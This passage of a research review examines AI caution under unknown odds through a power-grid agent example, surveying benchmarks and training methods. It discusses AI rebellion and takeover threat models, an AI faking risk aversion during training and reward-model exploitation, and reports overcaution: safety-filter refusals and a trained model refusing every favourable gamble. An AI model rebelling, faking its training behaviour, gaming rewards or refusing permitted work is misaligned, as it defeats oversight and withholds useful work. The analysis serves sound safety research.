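Opus 5's attention to context comes with less predictable answers. Mikaelson and colleagues write that it is the most stable of four frontier models, but their stability figures are spreads, so a larger figure means less stability. When they repeated an identical prompt, Opus 5's certainty equivalent had a standard deviation of 0.31 tokens, while no other model's exceeded 0.04. Showing the sure amounts together instead of one at a time changed Opus 5's certainty equivalent by 1.46 tokens and left the other three models' unchanged.

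Some risk-averse choices, however, barely changed when the prompts were reworded. In a few scenarios, the low outcome crossed a threshold with a stated consequence, such as a bridge closing or a bank being seized. Rewording these prompts moved the certainty equivalent by only 0.01 to 0.06 on a normalised scale, compared with 0.15 to 0.24 where the low outcome was just a smaller quantity. Mikaelson and colleagues tentatively suggest that some models treat such a threshold as inviolable. That would resemble a cap on the probability of harm, although a very low utility for crossing the threshold would produce the same choices. The bad outcome also had a probability of one half, so a model that refuses this gamble might still accept a 1 in 100 chance of disaster.

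Claude Opus 5.5 refused so many questions that Mikaelson and colleagues left it out of the main analysis. It refused every time when the tokens were its own and 69 per cent of the time when they belonged to a person. The refusals don't look like a considered policy. In the autonomy scenario, the model refused 89 per cent of the time when the gamble came first in the prompt and 1 per cent when the sure option did. It also refused some numerical gambles with no context up to a third of the time. The refusals came from a safety filter, with no reasons provided.

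Refusing isn't cautious in the way asking is. In the grid example, refusing amounts to declining the change, and even maximality rules out declining when the agent can ask.

### Whether a model's attitude carries over between tasks

In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) tested six models and 100 people on tasks that did not state the odds. The tasks were flying a simulated drone through hidden winds, judging the urgency of patients from changing vital signs, and investing in a simulated market. In each task, participants rated the danger from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared these ratings with how cautiously the participants acted. This distinguishes agents that underestimate a danger from those that recognise and accept it.

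Five of the six models kept the same order, from most cautious to most aggressive, in all three tasks. The sixth, Grok 4, was the most aggressive with the drone and the most cautious with patients and investments. With Grok 4 included, the rank correlation between the drone task and either of the others is 0.33, which chance could easily produce with six models. The evidence for a general risk attitude is therefore suggestive, but it depends on excluding Grok 4.

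The models also covered a much narrower range of attitudes than the people did. Sun and colleagues attribute this to training that averages over many people's feedback, though they can't test that explanation from behaviour alone. If it's right, running several models would give an operator less variety in caution than a human committee would.

Although these tasks involve unknown odds, they don't measure ambiguity aversion. A model might rate the danger at 30 after seeing plenty of evidence or by guessing, and the rating is the same either way. To detect ambiguity aversion, researchers would need to hold the rating fixed and vary how much evidence supports it.

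### Asking at the right time

The grid agent's safest option is to ask the engineer, so it matters whether language models ask when they should. The available tests cover unclear wishes and wording, which are easier to score than unknown odds.

In *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) define when an agent needs to ask a question. If one action is acceptable under every remaining possibility, the agent should take it. If each possibility allows some action but no single action suits them all, it should ask. If nothing can satisfy the request, it should propose the smallest permitted change to the request. Suppose a group is choosing a flat and hasn't said whether it prefers a balcony or a garden. If the same flat is best either way, the agent has no reason to ask. An averaging agent reasons similarly when it declines to pay for an audit that couldn't change its decision.

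The benchmark has 4,320 tasks in matched pairs. Both tasks in a pair contain the same kind of uncertainty, but one requires the agent to intervene, by asking a question or proposing a change, while in the other it should simply act. GPT-6 Astra made the right decision in 93 per cent of tasks and got both tasks right in 86 per cent of pairs. It made 321 errors, 303 of them where it should have acted. It therefore got about 14 per cent of the tasks that called for action wrong, and fewer than 1 per cent of those that called for intervention. Claude Sonnet 5 made 551 errors, 468 of them where it should have acted.

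For an agent that could cause a catastrophe, asking too often is better than asking too rarely, because a needless question does far less harm than a disaster. But needless questions also do harm that is harder to see, since an engineer who gets too many may start approving changes without reading them.

The tendency to intervene depends heavily on the prompt. On a second set of 1,080 tasks, Li and colleagues compared their original instructions with a version that spelled out what each kind of answer had to contain. With no additional training, GPT-6 Astra's success on matched pairs rose from 77 to 98 per cent, and Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also improved. The tasks and the available information were the same, so much of the apparent overcaution came from unclear instructions about the answer.

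Once GPT-6 Astra had asked a necessary question, it used the answer well. In a two-step version with 540 tasks that required intervention, it chose a correct final action in 99.1 per cent of cases, and in 99.8 per cent when it received the feedback without having to ask. Gemini 3.1 Pro usually failed at the first step because it wrapped its answers in formatting that the scoring program rejected, so those failures are weak evidence about its judgment.

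*Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that models make the opposite mistake in ordinary conversation. They rarely ask for clarification when answering an ambiguous question, even though they can often recognise the ambiguity when explicitly asked to judge it. One test question, "What is the flower of the dead in Spanish?", could be a request for a literal translation or for the flower's usual name. Extra context sometimes helped the models recognise the ambiguity but made them even less likely to raise it.

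The two results are compatible, because Li and colleagues list asking among the permitted responses, whereas a model given an ordinary question is expected to answer it. A model may therefore ask too often when its instructions offer that option and too seldom when they don't. A designer who wants the grid agent to consult the engineer should make asking an explicit option and say when to use it. The agent would still have to judge whether the danger is uncertain enough to justify a question, and neither study tests that judgment.

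### A combination that these tests leave out

None of these studies combines unknown odds, very small probabilities and irreversible harm. The urn tests have unknown odds, but the worst outcome is winning nothing. Mikaelson and colleagues raise the stakes to $10 million, but their gambles always have even odds, and they suggest studying rare, extreme outcomes in future work. Sun and colleagues' simulated drones and patients can come to harm, but every trial starts afresh, so no harm carries over to the next.

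A fuller test might use four versions of the power-grid example, which would distinguish between the main rules. In the table, the smooth agent's coefficient is 0.02 and the robust cap is 0.0005.

| Version of the example | Averaging | Smooth | Maxmin | Robust cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every model gives a 0.00028 chance of catastrophe | act | act | act | act |
| Three models disagree, with the original weights | act | ask | ask | ask |
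| The pessimistic model's weight falls to one in a million | act | act | ask | ask |
| Original weights, but the only alternative is a blackout worth −5,000 | act | act | act | blackout |

The first version is a control. If a language model asks even in this version, it may be avoiding the action itself or misjudging the arithmetic, so its caution in the other versions wouldn't be evidence of ambiguity aversion. None of the versions has the exact ties that make the urn results hard to interpret.

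A model's answers to such questions might still be a poor guide to what it would do when running a grid. Mikaelson and colleagues cite evidence that models' stated preferences correlate only weakly with their behaviour as agents, and that models can sometimes detect when a test is artificial. A more convincing experiment would put the model in charge of a working simulation, let it discover that its forecasts disagree, and record whether it contacts the engineer without a reminder in the prompt.

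## Whether caution about unknown odds can be trained

An agent can learn from most of its mistakes, but developers can't let it cause catastrophes so that it learns to avoid them. They have to train caution on cases where mistakes do little harm, then hope that it carries over to cases where mistakes would be disastrous.

Training in simulation avoids real harm, but catastrophes can still be too rare for the agent to learn from. Suppose the power-grid agent trains on 1,000 simulated changes, each with a 0.00028 chance of catastrophe. About three-quarters of these training runs contain no catastrophe. In those runs, acting earns 10 every time and asking earns 6, so the agent learns to act. Developers can make simulated catastrophes more common, but the agent may then learn the odds they chose instead of how to behave when the odds are unknown.

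Single outcomes also can't teach an agent how well supported a probability is. *What a Calibrated Probability Hides* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a Van Gogh painting that leaves half its viewers content and half sad. There may be two groups of viewers who interpret it differently, or every viewer may be torn between the two feelings. Standard training scores one prediction against one observed answer at a time, so the average score depends only on how often each answer occurs, which is the same in both cases. For the same reason, single outcomes don't distinguish the well-tested grid from the one where three models disagree.

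The two grids differ in how often repeated changes fail. On the well-tested grid, two independent changes would both fail about 8 times in 100 million. On the other grid, they would both fail about 1.1 times in a million, or 14 times as often, because one failure suggests that the pessimistic model is true. An agent could therefore learn the difference from data that include several outcomes for each system.

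Li and colleagues trained language models to list the beliefs that might lie behind people's answers, estimate how common each belief is and predict how its holders would respond. The training used Bayes' rule to credit each observed answer to the beliefs most likely to have produced it. This reduced the error in predicting different groups' answers by up to 44 per cent compared with the best alternative. The data are about human opinions, not danger, but an agent that could list rival models of the world in this way would have the inputs that a cautious decision rule needs.

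### Risk aversion over an AI's own resources

The closest experiments on training caution concern risk aversion, mostly with stated odds and with the AI's own money at stake. They don't train ambiguity aversion about harm to other people. They follow a proposal by the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill in Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (June 2026).

Thornley and MacAskill are worried about an AI with goals that its developers didn't intend, which might rebel because it has little to lose. They suggest paying AIs for their work and training them to value each extra unit of money or computing power less than the one before. Their target utility function for wealth w is:

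u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

The coefficient α measures risk aversion. If α is 0.01 per dollar, utility is 0.63 at $100 and 0.98 at $400, and it can never exceed 1. Suppose the AI thinks rebelling would give it an even chance of vast wealth or nothing. Rebelling then has an expected utility of 0.5. If the AI thinks there is a 51 per cent chance that humans will pay what they promise, promising it about $394 is enough to make it cooperate. Spread over time at a 10 per cent discount rate, that is roughly 10 cents a day. Given the same probabilities, an AI that maximised its expected wealth would demand about 98 per cent of everything it could win by rebelling.

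Too much risk aversion causes a different problem. An AI with a risk-aversion coefficient (α) of 0.1 would rather steal $10 with a 99 per cent chance of success than cooperate for a 51 per cent chance of $394. Thornley and MacAskill think a wide range of lower coefficients would work. If α were one in a million, the AI would be nearly neutral about gambles of $1,000, and the promised payment would have to be about $3.9 million, which might still be affordable if the AI were very capable.

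Trainers can reward this behaviour accurately because the AI's other income doesn't affect the right answer. If Y is independent income that the AI will receive whatever it chooses, then

E[e^(−α(X+Y))] = E[e^(−αX)] · E[e^(−αY)]

The second factor is the same for every option, so it never changes their ranking. A trainer therefore doesn't have to know what the AI owns or expects to earn.

None of this makes an agent careful about a power grid. Suppose the grid agent has this utility function with α = 0.01, and earns $400 for a successful change, $300 for asking the engineer and nothing if there is a catastrophe. It would make the change unless the chance of catastrophe was above about 0.03, so it would act even if it knew the pessimistic model was true. If a catastrophe also put the agent $500 in debt, it would ask once the chance was above about 0.0002. But it would also ask on the well-tested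 grid, because it maximises expected utility and so considers only the average chance of 0.00028.

The mathematics is still close to what ambiguity aversion requires. The smooth model applies the same exponential curve to an option's expected utility under each world model, whereas Thornley and MacAskill apply it to the AI's wealth. One of their suggested training methods also resembles choosing under unknown odds, because the AI would choose between real lotteries with small prizes and, in some of them, would have to estimate the probabilities itself.

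### Objections to the proposal

The scheme works only if the AI thinks payment is more likely than a successful rebellion. Thornley and MacAskill accept that it would fail for an AI powerful enough to be nearly certain of winning. They hope to use earlier, weaker AIs to expose hidden goals and help with safety research.

They also accept that a risk-averse AI could be too worried about catastrophe. An AI that cared about human welfare might refuse a useful instruction because it slightly raised the chance of a terrible future, or might do something drastic to prevent one. They answer that the AI could spend its pay on softening a catastrophe. If it were 90 per cent sure it could do this, it would tolerate an instruction that made catastrophe up to ten times as likely, because the chance of an unsoftened catastrophe would be no higher than before. The pay makes the AI more obedient, but it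 would also make the grid agent more willing to carry out a dangerous change.

In the forum discussion *risk averse ais*, one commenter prefers risk-seeking AIs because a rebellion with little chance of success would give humans strong evidence of danger. One objection is that catching an AI this way requires letting it attempt something that might succeed. The same commenter suggests that risk-averse AIs might do nothing, or take deals until a later AI seizes control. Another doubts that anything like current training could make risk aversion carry over to a superintelligent AI. Thornley and MacAskill are optimistic because they think risk aversion is a simple target, easy to reward and compatible with many underlying goals. But an AI that already had ambitious goals might pretend to be risk-averse during training, and they admit that nobody can test its risk aversion by offering it a real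 chance to take over.

### From small prizes to enormous ones

Researchers can at least test whether risk aversion carries over to much larger imaginary stakes. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small language model, on gambles with prizes of up to $100. They then offered it gambles over resources many orders of magnitude greater than the world economy. The safer option in each question stood for cooperating with humans, and the riskier one for rebelling.

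| Training method | Safe choices at astronomical stakes |
|---|---|
| None | about 2% |
| Fine-tuning on worked answers | about 70% |
| The same, with some questions whose best options are exactly tied | about 70% |
| Preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers | about 52% |
| Steering, which alters the model's internal activations as it answers | about 39% |

The workshop abstract of the same paper gives slightly lower figures for the first three methods and describes the steering results as mixed. In both versions, the effect is large for training that never involved more than $100, but it is far from a safeguard. A model that made the safe choice 70 per cent of the time, independently each time, would make ten safe choices in a row only about 3 per cent of the time.

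Zhang and colleagues found similar effects in other small models, but the methods don't transfer reliably to every model. When Dhoot and colleagues later repeated the fine-tuning recipe on Qwen3.8-27B, the share of safe choices at medium to astronomical stakes stayed at 19 per cent. On Gemma-4-31B, the version with tied options raised it from 14 to 89 per cent.

### Training a cautious character

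The later study, *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026), mainly tests whether a model can learn risk aversion from a description of the kind of agent it should be. The description, called a constitution, has 8 to 13 first-person statements. One is "I am risk-averse, not timid", and others set out the exponential utility function with α = 0.01.

The teacher is a copy of the model with the constitution in its prompt, and the student is the same model without it. The student answers 960 open-ended questions about matters such as careers, research budgets and insurance, and training makes its answers more like those the teacher would give. The questions include no menus of gambles with stated odds, so the student never practises the format of the main test.

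Dhoot and colleagues tried 12 versions of the constitution on four models. The table shows results for the version that worked best on each model's main test. Each pair of figures shows the share of answers that matched the target utility function before and after training.

| Model | Large sums of money | Odds given in words | Favourable gambles | Lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 44% → 54% | 70% → 100% | 100% → 97% | 39% → 33% |
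| Gemma-4-12B | 10% → 86% | 86% → 95% | 100% → 59% | 16% → 32% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 19% → 39% | 19% → 97% | 100% → 98% | 28% → 28% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 14% → 91% | 97% → 100% | 100% → 0% | 15% → 15% |

The test that gives odds in words comes closest to ambiguity, because it uses terms such as "likely" and "unlikely" rather than numerical probabilities. All four trained models did very well on it, and Qwen3.8-27B improved greatly. When fine-tuned on worked answers instead, that model scored 67 per cent.

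A high score doesn't show that a model is more cautious when the odds are unknown. Under the constitution, the model should turn each verbal probability into a number and then calculate expected utility. A model that does this removes the ambiguity before it chooses, so it would treat an "unlikely" failure the same way whether the word summarised thousands of tests or one engineer's hunch. Both Gemma models also scored highly before training, which left little room for improvement.

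Gemma-4-31B refused all 64 gambles in the favourable column, where the right answer is to take the gamble. It was also over-cautious whenever it had to divide a budget, usually putting nothing into the gamble, and its typical answer was too short to contain any calculation. The same model took all 64 gambles when it had the constitution in its prompt, so the fault arose in training. It scored 100 per cent on all three tests with reworded questions or new formats in which the cautious option was correct, so a researcher who ran only those tests would have concluded that the training had worked perfectly.

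The training also didn't reliably make models more careful with other people's lives. Gemma-4-31B became much more cautious about its own money and computing time, but its choices about saving lives did not change. This is partly by design, since the constitution limits the model's caution to its own resources. But a catastrophe mainly harms others, so developers can't rely on an agent's caution about its own resources to make it avoid catastrophes.

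As a side effect, the training made all four models, on average, more inclined to prefer a smaller reward now to a larger one later. This could make an agent less careful, because an agent that dislikes waiting has a reason not to consult an engineer. In Qwen3.8-27B, the preference rose from 33 per cent of answers to 78 per cent. Part of the rise probably came from the training procedure itself, because a control version trained to act like the keeper of a small mineral museum reached 53 per cent.

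### Objectives that guard against bad outcomes

Developers can also change what training rewards. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way to train language models, builds a reward model from people's comparisons of answers and uses it to score new answers. The language model then learns to produce answers with a high average score. Many good answers can therefore make up for a rare terrible one.

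*Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) describes an early alternative, tested on GPT-2 and GPT-J, that optimises a measure of risk instead of the average. The usual measure is conditional value-at-risk, here the average score of the worst fraction α of answers. This α is unrelated to Thornley and MacAskill's coefficient. Suppose one model gives answers worth 1 nine times out of ten and −8 the tenth time, while another always gives answers worth 0. The first model has the higher average, 0.1. With α at 0.1, however, it scores −8 and the second scores 0, so training favours the second.

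A developer normally has to choose α before training. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026), Liu, Wu and colleagues trained a single model that can work at many values of α, so a medical service could select more caution than a creative-writing tool. In tests on language models with 70 million to 8 billion parameters, this approach performed about as well as training a separate model for each value. Setting α by adjusting some of the model's parameters was more reliable than describing it in the prompt. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) also found that prompts give only rough control over a model's attitude to risk, and that further training is more effective.

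These objectives still rely on the reward model's scores being accurate. If the reward model gives a dangerous answer a high score, that answer is never counted among the worst ones. The objectives are risk-averse about which answer the trained model will produce, but they don't account for uncertainty about the scores.

### Objectives that build in doubt about the reward

An ensemble brings in that doubt by scoring each answer with several reward models. Coste, Anwar and colleagues compared two ways of doing this in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). One uses the lowest score, which is maxmin applied to reward models. The other subtracts a penalty for disagreement:

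score = mean − λ × variance

Both greatly reduced a common failure where a model learns to exploit a reward model's mistakes, so its score rises while its answers get worse. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) found that ensembles of reward models reduce the problem but don't eliminate it, because all the reward models sometimes make the same mistake. Reward models that differed in their initial training gave better protection than those that differed only in the final stage of training, but they still shared some errors.

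Another weakness of the variance penalty is that it penalizes good surprises as much as bad ones. Suppose half the reward models score an action at 6 and half at 30, while all of them score asking at 6. Acting is never worse than asking, but its mean score is 18 and its variance is 144. With a λ of 0.1, the penalty lowers its score to 3.6, so the agent asks.

Variance can also understate a rare disaster. For the grid agent, the expected utility of acting has a mean of 7.2 and a variance of about 102 across the three models. With a λ of 0.01, the variance penalty lowers the value of acting to 6.2, so the agent acts. The smooth model, with the corresponding coefficient of 0.02, lowers it to 5.1, so the agent asks. The two rules nearly agree when the models differ only slightly, but the smooth model's exponential curve gives much more weight to the single very bad result. The exponential version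 is therefore the better choice for designers who want to penalise disagreement about catastrophes.

Distributionally robust preference optimisation allows for errors in the human comparisons used for training. It minimises the highest average loss under any distribution close to the data that developers collected, rather than the average loss on those data alone. In 2025, Xu, Vemuri and colleagues published two versions, one using Wasserstein distance and the other relative entropy. Both worked better than the standard method when people's preferences differed between training and use.

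The relative-entropy version gives extra weight to comparisons that the model gets badly wrong, much as Hansen and Sargent's imaginary opponent gives extra weight to bad outcomes. Suppose 90 per cent of the comparisons are routine, with a loss of 0.2, and 10 per cent involve irreversible actions, with a loss of 1.5. If each comparison's weight is multiplied by e raised to its loss, the second group's share of the total weight rises from 10 to 29 per cent, so the rare cases have more influence on training. However, reweighting can't add irreversible actions to data that include none.

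Li and colleagues mention several related methods that train a model to better serve whichever group of people it currently serves worst. These methods guard against ignoring a minority's preferences, but they don't address unknown odds. Everyone in the data may want the power grid to stay on without knowing how likely a change is to break it.

### Written principles

AI companies also describe in ordinary language how much caution they want, as Anthropic does in the constitution it uses in training its Claude models. Anthropic asks the model to imagine a thousand different users sending the same message and to choose the best response to all of them. It says some information is so dangerous that the model should withhold it even if only one requester in a million would misuse it.

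Imagining many users sending the same request replaces doubt about one person's intent with an estimate of the proportion who would misuse the answer. If answering is worth 1 to an honest user, and one user in a million would use the answer to cause harm H, answering a million people is worth about 1,000,000 − H, so the model should refuse only if H is more than about a million. This averaging works well if someone can estimate the proportion. If the true proportion could be anywhere from one in 100,000 to one in 10 million, the level of harm that justifies refusal varies by a factor of 100, and imagining users does not reveal which figure is right.

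When Claude has reason to depart from what people have asked of it, Anthropic recommends the most cautious action available, such as raising a concern or declining to continue. This resembles the rule of taking the reversible option when the models disagree. Under this advice, the grid agent would ask the engineer. The advice is less helpful when waiting is also dangerous, because the agent then has to work out which option is the cautious one.

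Anthropic balances this with a warning that an unhelpful response is never automatically safe. Gemma-4-31B's refusal of every favourable gamble is a good example of what the warning is meant to prevent. In its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI similarly asks agents to limit side effects, prefer steps that people can undo, and check before doing something that may be hard to reverse.

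Dhoot and colleagues found some evidence that the phrasing of such principles affects what a model learns. On all four models, statements of identity such as "I am risk-averse" worked better than procedures beginning with words like "Whenever a decision…". Adding worked examples usually made the results worse. But the constitutions in that study contained an exact formula for the model's own money. The principles described here don't include a method for comparing a well-tested 0.00028 chance of catastrophe with an average of three conflicting guesses, so a model could follow them all and still treat the two grids alike.

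### Training cases for ambiguity

A test of ambiguity aversion needs cases that have the same average risk but differ in how strongly the evidence supports that average. Even work on uncertainty can easily omit such cases. *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) divides test questions into known risk, ambiguity over a known family of distributions, and uncertainty so deep that people can't say how far to trust their own priors. Its benchmark concentrates on the last group and leaves ambiguity for a later study.

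Developers could build suitable cases by scaling down the power-grid example until failures are frequent and harmless. For example, an agent could run a simulated workshop where a new machine setting is worth 10 if it works and −90 if it ruins a batch, while asking a supervisor is worth 6. The chance of failure is 1, 10 or 100 per cent under three models, which have weights of 90, 9 and 1 per cent. The expected value of using the setting is then 9, 0 or −90, depending on the model, and the weighted average is 7.2. These values are almost exactly the same as in the power-grid example.

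Developers would have to choose the rule they want before they could mark any answer as correct. The smooth model is a reasonable choice because it responds both to disagreement and to evidence. With its coefficient at 0.02, it gives these answers:

| Case | What the agent knows | Average value of acting | Smooth value of acting | Value of asking | Correct choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-tested setting | 2.8% failure rate from a very long record | 7.2 | 7.2 | 6 | act |
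| Rival models | 1%, 10% or 100%, with the weights above | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6 | ask |
| Minor disagreement | 2.4% or 3.2%, equally likely | 7.2 | 7.2 | 6 | act |
| Rival models after one clean trial | 1% or 10%, since the trial rules out 100% | 8.3 | 8.2 | 6 | act |
| Rival models and a busy supervisor | 1%, 10% or 100%, with the weights above | 7.2 | 5.1 | 4 | act |
| Known danger | 8% failure rate from a very long record | 2 | 2 | 6 | ask |

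The average chance of failure is 2.8 per cent in each of the first three cases. An agent that considers only this average would act in all three, while one that avoids acting at any sign of disagreement would ask in the second and third. The remaining cases test whether the agent becomes less cautious when evidence arrives, whether it accepts a risk when asking has greater downsides, and whether it recognises a danger that everyone agrees on.

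If developers rewarded the agent for what happens in the workshop, ordinary reinforcement learning would wrongly teach it to act, because over many rounds with rival models acting earns 7.2 on average and asking earns 6. Developers might instead average its rewards separately under each model and apply the smooth rule to those averages. The best policy would then be to act in a randomly chosen 40 per cent or so of the cases with rival models and ask in the rest, because mixing the two options is a hedge. To get consistent behaviour, developers should train the agent on the correct choice for each case, as Zhang and colleagues did for money gambles.

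Character training could teach the same behaviour through a statement such as "I treat a guessed risk as somewhat worse than a measured risk of the same size, but I still act when the difference is too small to matter." Comparing both methods on the same cases would show whether such a statement helps the agent handle situations unlike those in training.

### Measuring excess and lack of caution

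An agent might choose wrongly because it misjudges the odds or applies the wrong rule. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) separate these errors by asking a model for a probability before mentioning any stakes. In a fresh conversation, they give it the same evidence and the costs of each mistake, then ask for a probability and a decision. They use 200 cases from 20 datasets, with five pairs of costs and eight ways of describing each choice.

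Small models often changed their stated probability when only the stakes had changed, or chose an action that their own probability did not support. Fine-tuning made them much more coherent, even on subjects and descriptions that were new to them. But it taught them to act on a single probability, so the same training would teach an agent to ignore ambiguity. A test of how an agent handles ambiguity should require it to report the range of plausible models of the risk and their weights, as well as the average.

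Yamin and colleagues also replaced the consequences of a mistake in some questions with irrelevant text of the same length. The correct response was then to identify the missing information and decline to decide. Designers could do the same with the evidence behind a probability by replacing a long test record with details about the workshop's opening hours. The stated probability would still be 2.8 per cent, but a good agent would detect that nothing supported it. Models trained to spot missing information became worse at making decisions when nothing was missing, so Yamin and colleagues used one model to check for gaps and another to decide. This gave the best overall accuracy for five of six models, and the same arrangement might suit an agent that has to decide when to consult an engineer.

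The results should report excess caution, which is how often the agent asks when it should act, separately from lack of caution, which is how often it acts when it should ask. A single average could hide a serious fault, because an agent that always asked would score highly on any test with many dangerous cases. Scoring matched pairs also helps. The agent would earn a point only if it acted in the case with the well-tested setting and asked in the case with the rival models, so an agent that always asked would score zero.

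Designers should reserve some subjects and descriptions, and much higher stakes, for the final test. They can raise the stakes without changing the expected values by dividing every failure probability by ten and increasing the loss from 90 to about 1,000. Repeating this gives the odds and losses of the power grid. Designers should also vary who suffers the loss, because training a model to protect its own money did not reliably make it more careful with lives.

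Two controls would help to interpret any improvement. Training a model on an unrelated character would show how much of the change came from the training process itself. Training another model only to be risk-averse would show whether the cases isolate ambiguity, because that model should act the same way in the well-tested setting as in the case with rival models.

The number of questions matters because one failure to ask could cause a catastrophe. Dhoot and colleagues used 64 questions for odds expressed in words. By the rule of three, an agent that made no mistakes on 64 independent questions could still have an error rate of almost 5 per cent. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 dangerous cases with no mistakes.
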